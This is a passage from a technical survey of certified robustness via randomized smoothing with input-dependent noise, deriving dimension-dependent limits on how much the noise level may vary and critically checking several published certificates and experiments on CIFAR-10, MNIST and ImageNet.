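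The fairest comparison for ANCER is with isotropic per-input noise in the same experiment, because both methods use the same networks and rely on a memory. Fixed noise gives a stronger guarantee because it needs no memory, so the rise from 51% to 77% on CIFAR-10 reflects both larger regions and a weaker guarantee.

Results from different papers are even harder to compare. For Gaussian-trained CIFAR-10 networks at radius 0.5, Alfarra and colleagues' isotropic search reached 47.8% in their own experiments, 62% in those of Eiras and colleagues and 15% in those of Rumezhak and colleagues. ANCER reached 77% in Eiras and colleagues' experiments but only 43% in Rumezhak and colleagues'. The 1% for fixed noise in RANCER's table suggests that Rumezhak and colleagues used a single network trained with weak noise, whereas Eiras and colleagues took the best of four. RANCER's 48% is therefore an improvement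 over ANCER's 43% in the same experiments, but it cannot be compared with the 77%.

Pfrommer and colleagues used ANCER as a baseline for their projection method, but removed its memory because, they argue, a classifier that changes after every input makes it unclear what the certificate describes. They measured each ellipsoid as if the classifier used that ellipsoid's noise at every input, and treated the result as an upper bound on what any data-dependent ellipsoidal method could certify. This claim is slightly too strong, because a better optimizer might find larger ellipsoids.

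On CIFAR-10, fixed noise gave a median certified volume of 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ with a plain accuracy of 87.8%, ANCER gave 10⁻³⁸⁸¹ with 87.4%, and the projection method gave 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ with 85.8%. A ball with ANCER's median volume has a radius about 45% larger than one with the median volume for fixed noise, and the projection method's radius is about 70% larger than ANCER's. The projection method uses the same noise for every input, so its certificate is sound without a memory.

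## How far noise levels may differ between nearby inputs

The one-dimensional counterexample to the plug-in radius used noise levels of 1 and 0.02, a factor of 50 apart. In 3,072 dimensions, a factor of less than 3 was enough for a counterexample. To certify a system without a memory, we therefore need to know how much the noise level at a nearby point can differ from the level at x before the vote at x guarantees nothing about that point. Súkeník and colleagues worked out the exact worst case and found that, for images, the two levels must agree to within a few per cent.

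### The worst base classifier for two noise levels

Let x₀ be the input to certify and x₁ = x₀ + δ the perturbed input, with noise levels σ₀ and σ₁, and let N be the number of input dimensions. As in the proof by Cohen and colleagues, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the worst-case classifier f among those that return class A on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x₀. This f returns another class, B, at the points z where the probability density of noisy copies of x₁ is highest relative to that of noisy copies of x₀.

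The log of the likelihood ratio is now

‖z − x₀‖²/(2σ₀²) − ‖z − x₁‖²/(2σ₁²) + N log(σ₀/σ₁).

If σ₀ = σ₁, the terms in ‖z‖² cancel and B occupies a half-space. Otherwise they remain, and points with the same ratio form spheres around the point

x₀ + δ · σ₀²/(σ₀² − σ₁²).

If σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, the sphere's centre lies beyond x₁ on the line from x₀. The ratio is highest at the centre, so B is the ball inside the sphere. If σ₁ is larger, the centre lies on the opposite side of x₀ from x₁. The ratio grows with distance from the centre, so B is everything outside the sphere. As the two noise levels approach each other, the centre moves to infinity and the sphere flattens into the boundary of the half-space.

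Suppose σ₀ = 0.5, σ₁ = 0.45, p_A = 0.999, N = 3,072 and the perturbation has norm 1. The centre is then about 5.3 from x₀, and the ball has a radius of about 27.1. Both inputs are well inside the ball, but A is still the majority class at x₀ because nearly all noisy copies of x₀ lie outside the ball, about 28 from the centre.

The probability that a noisy copy lands in a ball has no closed form. However, if we measure distances in multiples of the noise level, the squared distance from a noisy copy to the centre follows a non-central chi-squared distribution, which standard software can evaluate. Let F(λ, t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian vector in N dimensions lands within a distance √t of a point that is √λ from its mean. For σ₁ < σ₀ and a ball of radius ρ, the shares of B are

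at x₀: F(σ₀²‖δ‖²/(σ₀² − σ₁²)², ρ²/σ₀²)

at x₁: F(σ₁²‖δ‖²/(σ₀² − σ₁²)², ρ²/σ₁²).

To test a pair of inputs, we choose ρ so that the share at x₀ equals 1 − p_A, then compute the share at x₁ with the same ρ. If the result is below one half, no base classifier with this p_A can change the prediction, so x₁ is safe. If σ₁ > σ₀, B has the region outside the ball, and 1 − F replaces F in both lines. (The printed formula for the ball's radius in this case contains an algebra slip, which is harmless because p_A determines the radius.)

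Súkeník and colleagues also prove that this method never certifies a radius larger than the plug-in radius, σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A). The half-space from the equal-noise proof is still consistent with p_A, and its smoothed prediction changes at that distance regardless of the noise level at x₁. Input-dependent noise can therefore help only by giving x₀ a better σ₀, and variation in σ around x₀ can only reduce the radius.

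### Telling noise levels apart by length

The worst classifier is so effective in high dimensions because it can distinguish noise levels by the length of the noise. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Noise with σ = 0.45 has a length of about 24.9, with a similar spread, so the two lengths are nearly eight standard deviations apart.

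Consider a base classifier that returns B within a distance of 26.6 from x₀ and A everywhere else. With σ = 0.5, A gets 99.9% of the votes at x₀, which gives a plug-in radius of about 1.55. With σ = 0.45, B gets all but about one in ten million votes at the same point. Even a deterministic σ(x) could assign 0.5 to x₀ and 0.45 to a point arbitrarily close to it, and an arbitrarily small perturbation would then change the prediction.

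The noise level can hardly be estimated from a single pixel, but a noisy copy of an image contains N independent samples of the noise, which give an estimate of σ with a relative error of about 1/√(2N). That is 1.3% for N = 3,072, so a difference of 10% is easy to detect. In two dimensions, by contrast, lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.45 at the same point would raise B's worst-case share only from 0.1% to 0.12%, and σ₁ would have to fall to about 0.019 before B could win a majority.

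### The limit and its thresholds

The worst-case share of B at x₁ increases with the distance between the inputs. If B already has a majority when they coincide, no proof based on p_A can cover a point with noise level σ₁ at any distance. Theorem 2.4 of Súkeník and colleagues gives a condition for this. Let s = σ₁²/σ₀². If σ₁ < σ₀, certification is impossible whenever

log s + 1 − s < 2 log(1 − p_A)/N,

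where log is the natural logarithm. If σ₁ > σ₀, the condition is the same with s(N − 1)/N in place of s. The left side is zero when s = 1 and falls as the noise levels move apart. The right side is negative but approaches zero as N grows, so smaller differences are enough to satisfy the condition in higher dimensions.

The proof for σ₁ < σ₀ uses the case where the inputs coincide, in which B occupies a ball around them containing a share 1 − p_A of the noise at level σ₀. By the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on tail probabilities, at most a share (s·e^(1−s))^(N/2) of that noise is shorter than σ₁√N. If this share is below 1 − p_A, the ball's radius exceeds σ₁√N. More than half of the noise at level σ₁ is shorter than σ₁√N, so B is the predicted class at x₁. Taking logarithms gives the condition in the theorem.

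Corollary 2.5 is slightly weaker but easier to use. It rules out a certificate if

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−log(1 − p_A)/N)).

For a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999, −log(0.001) is 6.91, and dividing by the 3,072 input dimensions gives 0.00225. Its square root is 0.0474, so the threshold is √(1 − 2 × 0.0474), or about 0.951. The full theorem gives 0.953. The table shows the theorem's thresholds for three datasets. No certificate can cover a point where σ₁/σ₀ is below the threshold.

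| Dataset | Dimensions | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 | p_A = 0.99993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.993 |

The last column uses the highest lower bound on p_A that 100,000 samples can give at α = 0.001. Even if every noisy copy of an ImageNet photograph receives the same label, the certificate cannot extend to a point whose noise is 1% weaker. The limit on stronger noise is similar. For CIFAR-10 at p_A = 0.999, the certificate cannot extend to a point whose σ₁ is more than about 4.8% above σ₀.

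These bounds, which Súkeník and colleagues describe as very tight, are close but slightly too permissive. For CIFAR-10 at p_A = 0.999, evaluating the chi-squared distribution directly gives a threshold of about 0.961 instead of the bound's 0.953, so σ can fall by about 3.9%, not 4.7%, before B wins at zero distance.

A useful certificate must also cover points some distance away, where the noise levels have to be closer still. For similar noise levels in high dimensions, the exact test is well approximated by

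‖δ‖² + 2N(σ₁ − σ₀)² < R²,

where R = σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A) is the plug-in radius. A change in the noise level therefore acts like an additional perturbation at right angles to δ, with a length of √(2N) times the change in σ. For CIFAR-10, √(2N) is about 78, so changing σ by just 0.01 has the same effect as a perturbation of norm 0.78.

With σ₀ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.999, the plug-in radius is about 1.55. Covering a point at distance 1 requires σ₁ to be between about 0.485 and 0.515. At distance 1.5, the range narrows to about 0.495 to 0.505.

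The limit remains even when the runner-up class's probability p_B is estimated separately instead of being set to 1 − p_A. The same formulas apply with p_B in place of 1 − p_A, and Súkeník and colleagues see no reason why p_B should shrink as the dimension grows.

### Why the limit tightens with dimension

The corollary allows σ to differ by a relative amount of roughly √(−log(1 − p_A)/N), where N is the number of input dimensions. The ImageNet images in the table have 64 times as many dimensions as CIFAR-10 images, so the allowed difference is about eight times smaller. For p_A = 0.999, it is 0.6% for ImageNet and 4.7% for CIFAR-10.

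A general result about Gaussian distributions confirms this scale. *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* (Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad, 2018) bounds the largest difference between the probabilities that two Gaussians assign to the same event. For smoothing, this is the most that a class's share of the votes can change when the noise changes and the input stays the same. For isotropic Gaussians with variances σ₀² and σ₁² and the same mean, this largest difference is between 1/100 and 3/2 times the smaller of 1 and √N·|σ₁²/σ₀² − 1|. The constants are loose, but a relative change in variance far below 1/√N has little effect on the vote shares of any base classifier.

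For anisotropic noise, Devroye and colleagues replace √N·|σ₁²/σ₀² − 1| with √(Σᵢ λᵢ²), where λᵢ is the relative change in variance in dimension i. Changing the variance by 10% in ten dimensions gives 0.32, while changing it by 10% in all 3,072 gives 5.5. Noise that varied between inputs in only a few directions would therefore avoid most of the penalty for high dimension. ANCER can change thousands of noise strengths from one image to the next, so it doesn't have this advantage.

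These results compare nearby points. Two separate test images are much further apart, so σ can differ more between them. To see how much this helps, Súkeník and colleagues consider the same kind of images at increasing resolution. The distance between two images and the distance from an image to the decision boundary both grow as √N. To make full use of the distance to the boundary, the noise levels and certified radii must also grow as √N.

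If a certificate must cover a radius of c√N, log σ can change by at most about √(−log(1 − p_A)/N) over that distance. The semi-elasticity r, which limits the change in log σ per unit of distance, can therefore be at most √(−log(1 − p_A))/(cN). For two images at a distance of C√N, the largest possible difference in log σ is (C/c)·√(−log(1 − p_A)/N). The distance between the images and the certified radius both grow as √N, so these factors cancel and the variation in σ still shrinks as 1/√N.

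For example, suppose two images are 20 certified radii apart and p_A = 0.999. The thresholds in the table allow their noise levels to differ by a factor of up to about 2.6 on CIFAR-10, but only 1.13 on ImageNet. The true limits are lower because the thresholds assume zero distance between the inputs being compared.

### An independent argument for other kinds of noise

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in an appendix to *SmoothMix*, a paper about training smoothed classifiers. The noise in their theorem need not be Gaussian, but its components must be independent and identically distributed, with mean zero, variance 1 and a finite fourth moment. The system multiplies this noise by σ at x and by a different number, τ, at x′.

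Jeong and colleagues prove that if a class has probability p at x, and x′ is at most ½ away, the lowest probability the class can have at x′ is at most C/N, where C does not depend on the dimension. In high dimensions, a class that gets almost every vote at x can therefore get almost none at x′.

Their bad classifier returns the class only if ‖z − x‖²/N lies in a band around σ² just wide enough to contain a share p of the noisy copies of x. The band's width shrinks as 1/√N. For noisy copies of x′, the same quantity concentrates around τ², and a perturbation of norm ½ hardly changes it. As N grows, nearly all noisy copies of x′ fall outside the band.

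The printed proof has σ² + τ² where it should have |σ² − τ²|. Correcting this changes the constant C, but the bound is still C/N. C grows as 1/(σ² − τ²)² as the noise levels σ and τ approach each other, so the bound is useful only if their relative difference is large compared with 1/√N. This is the same scale as in the Gaussian results.

The argument is more general than the theorem of Súkeník and colleagues, since it also covers uniform and Laplace noise. It is much less precise, though, because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance of the squared length. For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, τ = 0.45 and p = 0.999, the bound exceeds 1 until the dimension reaches about 220,000, but the exact calculation already gives a near-total reversal of the vote at dimension 3,072.

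Súkeník and colleagues found the same obstacle in another type of certificate, which bounds the change in the vote using the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For Gaussians with different noise levels, this divergence grows in proportion to the input dimension N, even when the inputs are the same.

### What the limit rules out

The limit applies to any certificate that uses only the class probabilities at x₀ and covers points where σ is clearly different. A better proof cannot remove the limit, because the worst-case classifier has the measured p_A at x₀ but changes its prediction at x₁, so a certificate that covered x₁ would be false for that classifier.

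Searches that choose σ for each image therefore have no proof unless they use a memory. Súkeník and colleagues consider a version of Chen and colleagues' search in which the candidate noise levels are evenly spaced in variance. The two closest candidates have a ratio of about 0.968. On ImageNet, this ratio is below every threshold in the table, so a certificate cannot cover any point that receives a different noise level. On CIFAR-10, it is below the threshold for p_A = 0.9 but not for p_A = 0.99.

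Randomness in the search is also a problem. Alfarra and colleagues' search usually computes each gradient step from a single noisy copy of the image, so two runs on the same image can end at different values of σ. On ImageNet, a 1% difference in σ between runs would be enough to prevent certification, even if the image were not perturbed.

Súkeník and colleagues call the results of these searches invalid. They are right that the reported radii are unproven, but the limit does not show that they are false for the trained networks. The worst-case classifier changes its output because the noise is a few per cent stronger or weaker, and there is no obvious reason why a network trained to recognize objects in noisy images would behave that way.

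When σ₁ < σ₀, the worst-case classifier makes all its errors on short noise. Some evidence suggests that real networks behave differently. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) define a concentration property under which the base classifier makes no errors on noise below a certain length. They found that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may have this property for a significant share of inputs.

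Suppose f makes no errors on the shorter half of the noise vectors around x₀ at σ = 0.5. In 3,072 dimensions, practically all noise vectors at σ = 0.45 are shorter than the median length at σ = 0.5, so lowering σ to 0.45 makes the vote at x₀ nearly unanimous. This assumption does not protect against stronger noise, because the worst-case classifier then makes its errors on long noise vectors.

Measurements like these could in principle support a stronger certificate, because they rule out some of the classifiers that p_A alone allows. Li and colleagues apply this idea by estimating the class probability under a second noise distribution, such as one restricted to short lengths, and finding the largest radius consistent with both probabilities. In their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this certified larger radii than the standard proof. Their method keeps the main noise distribution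 fixed, as *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) points out, so extending it to input-dependent noise would require a new proof.

The limit applies only within each certified region, so points outside the region can have any noise level without affecting the certificate. *AdaptDel* (2025), which smooths with random deletions instead of Gaussian noise, summarizes the result more broadly, saying that the noise scale can vary only a little in practice because of the curse of dimensionality.

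If σ is constant throughout the certified ball, the worst-case classifier is again a half-space and the standard radius is sound. The constant noise level avoids the limit whether the proof uses a Lipschitz argument or the Neyman–Pearson lemma, although Sun and colleagues, whose method relies on a constant σ, attribute this to their use of the Lipschitz proof instead of the lemma. No Lipschitz argument could certify points with clearly different noise levels from p_A alone, because the worst-case classifier would still be a counterexample. If σ varies inside the ball, it must change slowly enough to stay within the limit at every distance. Súkeník and colleagues turn this requirement into a usable certificate.

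## Noise levels that change slowly with the input

A system can vary its noise without a memory if σ(x) changes so slowly that no point in a certified region has a noise level beyond the limit. Súkeník and colleagues built a certificate on this idea. They require a number r, the semi-elasticity, such that

|log σ(x₀) − log σ(x₁)| ≤ r‖x₀ − x₁‖

for every pair of inputs. With r = 0.01, the noise level changes by at most about 1% per unit of distance. Because σ(x) is a fixed function, every device that runs the classifier uses the same noise for the same input, and the order of the inputs doesn't matter.

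### Two noise levels to check at each distance

To certify a radius R around x₀, we have to rule out a changed prediction at every point x₁ within that distance, and each point can have its own noise level σ₁. We can't test them one by one, but Súkeník and colleagues prove a monotonicity theorem that makes most of these tests unnecessary. If the worst-case classifier can change the prediction at a given distance with some noise level, it can also do so at that distance with any level further from σ₀ in the same direction.

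The proof uses the shape of the worst-case classifier. When σ₁ is below σ₀, this classifier returns the wrong class B inside a ball. If B wins at x₁, then x₁ must lie inside the ball, and weaker noise around x₁ stays inside it more often. When σ₁ is above σ₀, the classifier returns the correct class A inside the ball. If x₁ is inside the ball, stronger noise leaves it more often. If x₁ is outside, A has less than half of the votes at any noise level.

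At distance R, the semi-elasticity keeps σ₁ between σ₀exp(−rR) and σ₀exp(rR), so only these two extremes need checking. The certified radius is the largest R at which B's worst-case share stays below one half for both extremes. Once the test fails at some distance, it fails at all larger ones, so the code tests distances in growing steps until one fails, then searches the last interval for the radius. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 15 to 20 seconds, compared with about 15 for fixed noise.

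The price of the varying noise follows from the approximate test for two noise levels. At distance R, σ can change by about rσ₀R, so in N dimensions the certified radius is approximately

σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A) / √(1 + 2Nr²σ₀²).

For a CIFAR-10 image with σ₀ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.999, setting r = 0.01 reduces the radius from the plug-in value of 1.55 to about 1.44. At that distance from the image, the noise level can range from 0.493 to 0.507.

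As σ changes faster, the certified radius soon becomes too small to be useful. Raising r to 0.07 would let σ double over a distance of 10, but it would reduce the certified radius in the same example to about 0.53.

The exact test is also numerically unstable when σ₁ is very close to σ₀, because the chi-squared functions then receive inputs too large for standard software to handle reliably. Súkeník and colleagues therefore never test a ratio σ₁/σ₀ closer to 1 than a chosen threshold, such as 0.9963 for CIFAR-10 at p_A = 0.999. This is safe by the monotonicity theorem, since testing a more extreme ratio than necessary can only shrink the radius. They choose the thresholds by inspecting plots for each input dimension, and could not make the method stable enough for ImageNet.

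A closed-form bound might remove that obstacle, but r would still have to be eight times smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 to give the same relative loss at the same σ.

### A noise level based on nearby training images

The certificate works for any σ(x) with a known r. Súkeník and colleagues chose

σ(x) = σ_b · exp(r(D(x) − m)),

where D(x) is the mean distance from x to its k nearest training images, σ_b is a base noise level and m is a constant that sets the overall scale. An image far from all others gets more noise. They reason that a network has to bend its decision boundary to fit dense clusters of training images, so isolated images are more likely to be far from the boundary.

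This function has semi-elasticity r because D(x) can't change faster than x moves. Moving x by one unit changes its distance to any training image by at most 1, so its mean distance to any fixed set of k images also changes by at most 1. D(x) is the smallest of these means over all sets of k images, so the same bound applies to it. The system has to store the training set, which takes about 150 megabytes for CIFAR-10, but classifying new inputs does not increase the storage.

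The experiments used k = 20 and r of 0.01 or 0.02. Súkeník and colleagues set m to 5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for MNIST, so that the lowest noise level in the test set was roughly σ_b. At r = 0.01, the average noise level was only about 5% above σ_b on CIFAR-10 and 3.5% on MNIST. The two most distant possible CIFAR-10 images are only about 55 apart, so at this r their noise levels can differ by at most a factor of 1.74, a much narrower range than the per-image searches allow.

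### Gains at low noise, losses at high noise

Súkeník and colleagues compared this design with fixed noise at σ = σ_b on networks trained with Gaussian noise. The design improved certified accuracy at σ_b = 0.12 and 0.25 but generally reduced it at 0.50. The improvement was clearest near the sampling cap. With this design the cap differs between images, so certified accuracy drops less abruptly there.

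They attribute the losses at 0.50 to the larger radii, since σ can drift further from σ₀ over a longer distance. The approximate formula gives the same pattern. On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.01, the variation in σ reduces the radius by about 0.4% at σ = 0.12, 2% at 0.25 and 7% at 0.50. The average noise level is about 5% higher than the baseline's, which at equal confidence raises the radius by the same percentage. This increase is larger than the reduction at the two lower noise levels but not at 0.50.

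This suggests that the gains come from using slightly more noise overall, and a control experiment in the paper's appendix supports this. Súkeník and colleagues tested fixed noise at the average of σ(x), which is 0.126, 0.263 or 0.53 on CIFAR-10. The input-dependent noise did not beat this baseline in certified accuracy at any of these three noise levels.

The table shows plain accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight training runs. The numbers in brackets measure how unevenly smoothing affects the ten classes, given as the standard deviation of accuracy across classes in percentage points.

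| Noise | σ_b = 0.12 | σ_b = 0.25 | σ_b = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at σ_b | 85.1 (7.6) | 79.2 (9.7) | 67.4 (12.2) |
| Varying, r = 0.01 | 85.2 (7.6) | 78.0 (9.9) | 67.3 (12.0) |
| Fixed at the average of σ(x) | 85.3 (7.6) | 78.0 (10.1) | 67.3 (12.3) |

Súkeník and colleagues conclude that none of the differences in plain accuracy between varying noise and fixed noise at σ_b is statistically significant. That is slightly too generous at σ_b = 0.25, where the drop of 1.2 points is about 2.5 times its standard error. Fixed noise at the higher average level has the same accuracy of 78.0%, so the variation in σ probably did not cause the drop. On MNIST, plain accuracy stayed within 0.05 points of the fixed-noise result at every level. The imbalance between classes hardly changed on either dataset.

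The networks in the table trained with constant noise. Súkeník and colleagues also tried training with input-dependent noise from the same formula. Training does not affect the validity of the certificate, so the noise can change at any rate. At a training rate of 0.04, certified accuracy at large radii rose and the classes became more balanced at σ_b = 0.12, where the standard deviation fell from 8.4 to 6.8 points. But plain accuracy fell, especially at higher noise levels. In a separate comparison at a training rate of 0.01, constant training noise at the average level worked better than input-dependent training noise at σ_b = 0.12 and about as well at 0.25.

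The choice of σ(x) suits a synthetic dataset in which one class lies in a narrow cone and the other surrounds it. Both classes are densest near the tip of the cone, where every point is close to the boundary, so distance to the neighbours is a good guide to distance from the boundary. In 18 dimensions, fixed noise at σ = 1.0 gave a plain accuracy of 86.0%, while varying noise with σ_b = 0.8 and r = 0.05 gave 88.6% and larger certified radii. In 400 dimensions, r had to be reduced to 0.005, and both methods gave a plain accuracy of 62.3%.

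Súkeník and colleagues acknowledge that they designed this dataset to favour their method. They suspect that σ(x) works less well on photographs because the Euclidean distance between two images is a poor measure of how much their content differs, and suggest looking for a better metric. A better metric would direct the noise to the right images but would not loosen the limit on r.

### Learning the noise level with a neural network

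Bergstrom, Sager and Anderson (2025) instead propose learning σ(x) from data with a network in *Certifiably Robust Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing via Lipschitz Standard Deviation Networks*. They normalize the network's weights during training to limit its Lipschitz constant, Lip(σ), which is the most that σ can change per unit of distance. The last layer adds a constant σ_min to a non-negative output, so the noise never falls below σ_min.

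Their smoothed classifier averages the base classifier's class scores over the noise instead of counting votes. The standard radius also holds for averaged scores. They mix a tiny constant into the scores so that each lies between p_min and 1 − p_min. Under these conditions, they prove that Φ⁻¹ of each averaged score changes by at most L per unit of distance, where

L = (1/σ_min)(1 + 2·Lip(σ)·K).

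The certified radius is then (1/2L)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are now the two highest averaged scores. If σ is constant, Lip(σ) is zero and the formula reduces to the standard radius.

The factor K contains the effect of dimension. Let q be the value that a chi-squared variable with N degrees of freedom exceeds with probability p_min, let f be that variable's density, and let φ be the height of the standard bell curve. Then

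K = q·f(q) / φ(Φ⁻¹(p_min)).

For large N, the chi-squared distribution is close to a normal distribution with mean N and standard deviation √(2N). The density f(q) is then roughly φ(Φ⁻¹(p_min))/√(2N), and q is roughly N, so K is about N/√(2N), or √(N/2). MNIST has 784 dimensions, so √(N/2) is 19.8, and the exact value of K at p_min = 10⁻⁷ is about 21.6.

L has two terms because moving the input changes the averaged score in two ways. It moves the centre of the noise, which contributes 1/σ, as in the Lipschitz proof for fixed noise. It also changes the strength of the noise, which contributes the term with K. The worst base classifier for this second term distinguishes noise levels by the length of the noise vector. The printed proof covers only directions in which σ increases, but the same L also holds for directions in which σ decreases. The proof requires K to be largest at p_min. Bergstrom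 and colleagues checked this for MNIST by plotting the function, and they leave a general proof open.

This is the limit of Súkeník and colleagues in another form. With K ≈ √(N/2), L is about (1 + √(2N)·Lip(σ))/σ_min. A σ(x) with semi-elasticity r changes by about rσ₀ per unit of distance near x₀, so the approximate radius for the semi-elastic certificate corresponds to a constant of √(1 + 2N·Lip(σ)²)/σ₀. Both constants contain √(2N)·Lip(σ). Bergstrom and colleagues add the two effects because they bound each with its own worst classifier, although no single classifier can be the worst for both. At the same noise level, this makes their constant at most √2 times the semi-elastic one.

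Replacing σ(x) with σ_min can weaken the certificate more. For example, if σ_min is 0.65, the certificate for an input with σ(x) = 2 uses 0.65 instead of 2. The proof first derives a bound with σ(x) in the denominator, so a certificate based on the local noise level should be possible.

The certificate of Súkeník and colleagues is neither bounded regardless of confidence nor dependent on a memory, although Bergstrom and colleagues describe earlier certificates for input-dependent noise as one or the other. It also covers learned networks, because any network σ with Lipschitz constant Lip(σ) and positive minimum σ_min has a semi-elasticity of at most Lip(σ)/σ_min. The practical advantage of Bergstrom and colleagues' theorem is its closed form, which avoids the unstable non-central chi-squared functions.

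### Checking the MNIST experiment

Bergstrom and colleagues tested their method on MNIST with σ_min = 0.65, Lip(σ) = 0.5 and p_min = 10⁻⁷. The base classifier and the noise network each had one hidden layer of 200 units. They compared the method with fixed noise at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, using 1,000 noisy copies per image, but did not state the failure probability α. They report that their method matched the accuracy of weak noise at small radii and the robustness of σ = 1 at large radii, in a plot of radii up to 3.0. Certification took 9.29 milliseconds per image, compared with 9.27 for fixed noise at σ = 1, because choosing σ(x) takes only one run of a small network.

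These results do not fit the theorem. With the stated settings,

L = (1 + 2 × 0.5 × 21.6)/0.65 ≈ 35.

No score can exceed 1 − 10⁻⁷, and Φ⁻¹(1 − 10⁻⁷) is about 5.2, so the largest radius the theorem can certify for any image is 5.2/35, or about 0.15. On a plot whose radius axis runs to 3.0, certified accuracy should fall to zero within the first twentieth of the axis.

The looseness of L does not explain the gap. If σ can really change by 0.5 per unit of distance, the exact worst-case test at an image with σ = 0.65 gives a radius of only about 0.17, even at the highest permitted confidence. The semi-elasticity there is 0.5/0.65, or about 0.77, whereas Súkeník and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.02.

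The plotted radii would make sense if the learned noise level were almost constant. A radius of 3 requires L to be at most 1.73, and with σ_min = 0.65, Lip(σ) must then be below about 0.003. At that rate, moving the input a distance of 10 changes σ by no more than 0.03.

The training objective makes a nearly constant σ plausible. It rewards a large average certified radius, but L contains σ_min instead of σ(x). Increasing σ(x) at an image therefore affects the radius only through the averaged scores, which usually become less decisive with more noise. This favours keeping σ(x) at its minimum, and a penalty on large weights also pushes the network towards a flat function.

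If this is what happened, the method was essentially fixed noise at σ = 0.65, between two of the baselines. Such a classifier could well combine good accuracy at small radii with good robustness at large ones on an easy dataset like MNIST. The experiment has no fixed baseline at 0.65 to test this. The certificates could still be sound if the code used the trained network's actual Lipschitz constant and that constant was tiny, but the paper gives 0.5.

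Either the plotted radii use a much smaller constant than the stated one, or they do not follow from the theorem. Either way, they do not support the claim that this is the first certificate without a memory to outperform standard smoothing. Bergstrom and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction or a later version. They leave CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to future work. The dimension factor would be about 39 for CIFAR-10 and 314 for ImageNet, even before accounting for p_min.

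### Shifting the noise instead of rescaling it

The mean of the noise can also depend on the input. Anderson and Sojoudi (2022), in *Certified Robustness via Locally Biased Randomized Smoothing*, observe that zero-mean noise can't improve a linear classifier. Such a classifier chooses the class from the sign of a score g(x) = aᵀx + b, and averaging the score over zero-mean noise gives exactly g(x), no matter how strong the noise is or how its strength varies with x. The noise therefore needs a nonzero mean to move the decision boundary.

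A push of length α changes the score by at most α‖a‖. If we knew the true class of x, coded as +1 or −1, the best choice would be to push the score towards it. Anderson and Sojoudi instead use the label y of the nearest point in a stored set of training data. The smoothed score becomes

g(x) + αy‖a‖.

Only the mean of the noise affects this score, so the method needs no sampling and has no failure probability. As α grows, the classifier becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, whereas ordinary Gaussian smoothing approaches a constant answer as σ grows.

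UCAN's learned offsets also shift the noise according to the input, but its certificate holds the offset fixed. Anderson and Sojoudi account for the change in direction. Their certified radius is the smaller of two distances. One is the distance to the shifted decision boundary, |g(x) + αy‖a‖|/‖a‖. The other is the distance within which the nearest stored point is sure to keep the label y. If xᵢ is the stored point nearest to x, this second distance is the minimum of

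(‖x − xⱼ‖² − ‖x − xᵢ‖²) / (2‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖)

over all stored points xⱼ with the opposite label. Inside the certified ball, the direction of the push is therefore the same everywhere, and the mismatch between x and x + δ does not arise. Sun and colleagues later used a similar condition for the noise level itself.

This second distance also bounds the radius. It depends only on the stored data, so it does not grow with the classifier's confidence, and it cannot exceed the distance from x to the nearest stored point of the other class. If x is a stored point and the nearest one of the other class is 4 away, the radius is at most 2, even if the decision boundary is 100 away.

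This limit is needlessly strict for a confident linear classifier because the published formula doesn't use the bound on how far the boundary can move. Suppose the original boundary is 10 units from x and α is 1. Reversing the push moves the boundary by at most 1 unit, so the prediction is safe up to a distance of 9, regardless of the stored points.

For a nonlinear classifier, Anderson and Sojoudi replace ‖a‖ with the size of the gradient of g at x. The result is no longer an average over noise, except when g is linear. The certificate then also needs a bound on how fast the gradient changes, and good bounds are hard to compute for neural networks. The theory covers only two-class problems.

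The method raised both the average certified radius and the plain accuracy of a linear classifier on a two-dimensional dataset of interlocking spirals. The MNIST experiment used ten stored training images and a convolutional network trained to separate the digit eight from all other digits. With α = 10, accuracy under attack fell more slowly than with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.05 as the attack norm increased to 3.

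Those attacks targeted the original network, and Anderson and Sojoudi acknowledge that this may explain part of the resistance. An attacker who knew the ten stored images could instead reverse the push by moving the input towards one with the opposite label.

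## Choosing the noise in stages: cascaded and adaptive smoothing

The semi-elastic certificate allows σ(x) to vary so little because the noise level depends on the exact input, which an attacker controls. A system can instead choose the noise based on noisy copies of the input. The share of noisy copies that lead to a given choice changes slowly as the input moves, as does the share of votes for a class, so similar proofs can cover the choice too. One design takes votes at several noise levels in turn and stops at the first level that gives a confident result. Another uses a noisy copy to decide which parts of the image to examine next.

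### The cascade and its certificate

*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) uses a few fixed noise levels σ, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The system first takes a vote at the largest σ. If the leading class has more than a share p₀ of the votes, normally one half, the system returns it. Otherwise the system votes again at the next smaller σ, and it abstains if no class exceeds p₀ at any level. Heavy noise makes some images unrecognizable, and a well-behaved classifier then splits its votes, so a low share for the leading class suggests that the image needs less noise.

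Suppose the cascade returns class A at level σ_k. A perturbation can change this answer in two ways. Class A can lose its majority at σ_k, or another class can gain a majority at a higher level, where the cascade would stop before reaching σ_k. Each level uses the same noise for every input, so the Lipschitz proof applies to each one separately. With p₀ = ½, the certified radius is

R = min{ σ_kΦ⁻¹(p_A), σ_jΦ⁻¹(1 − p_{j,B}) },

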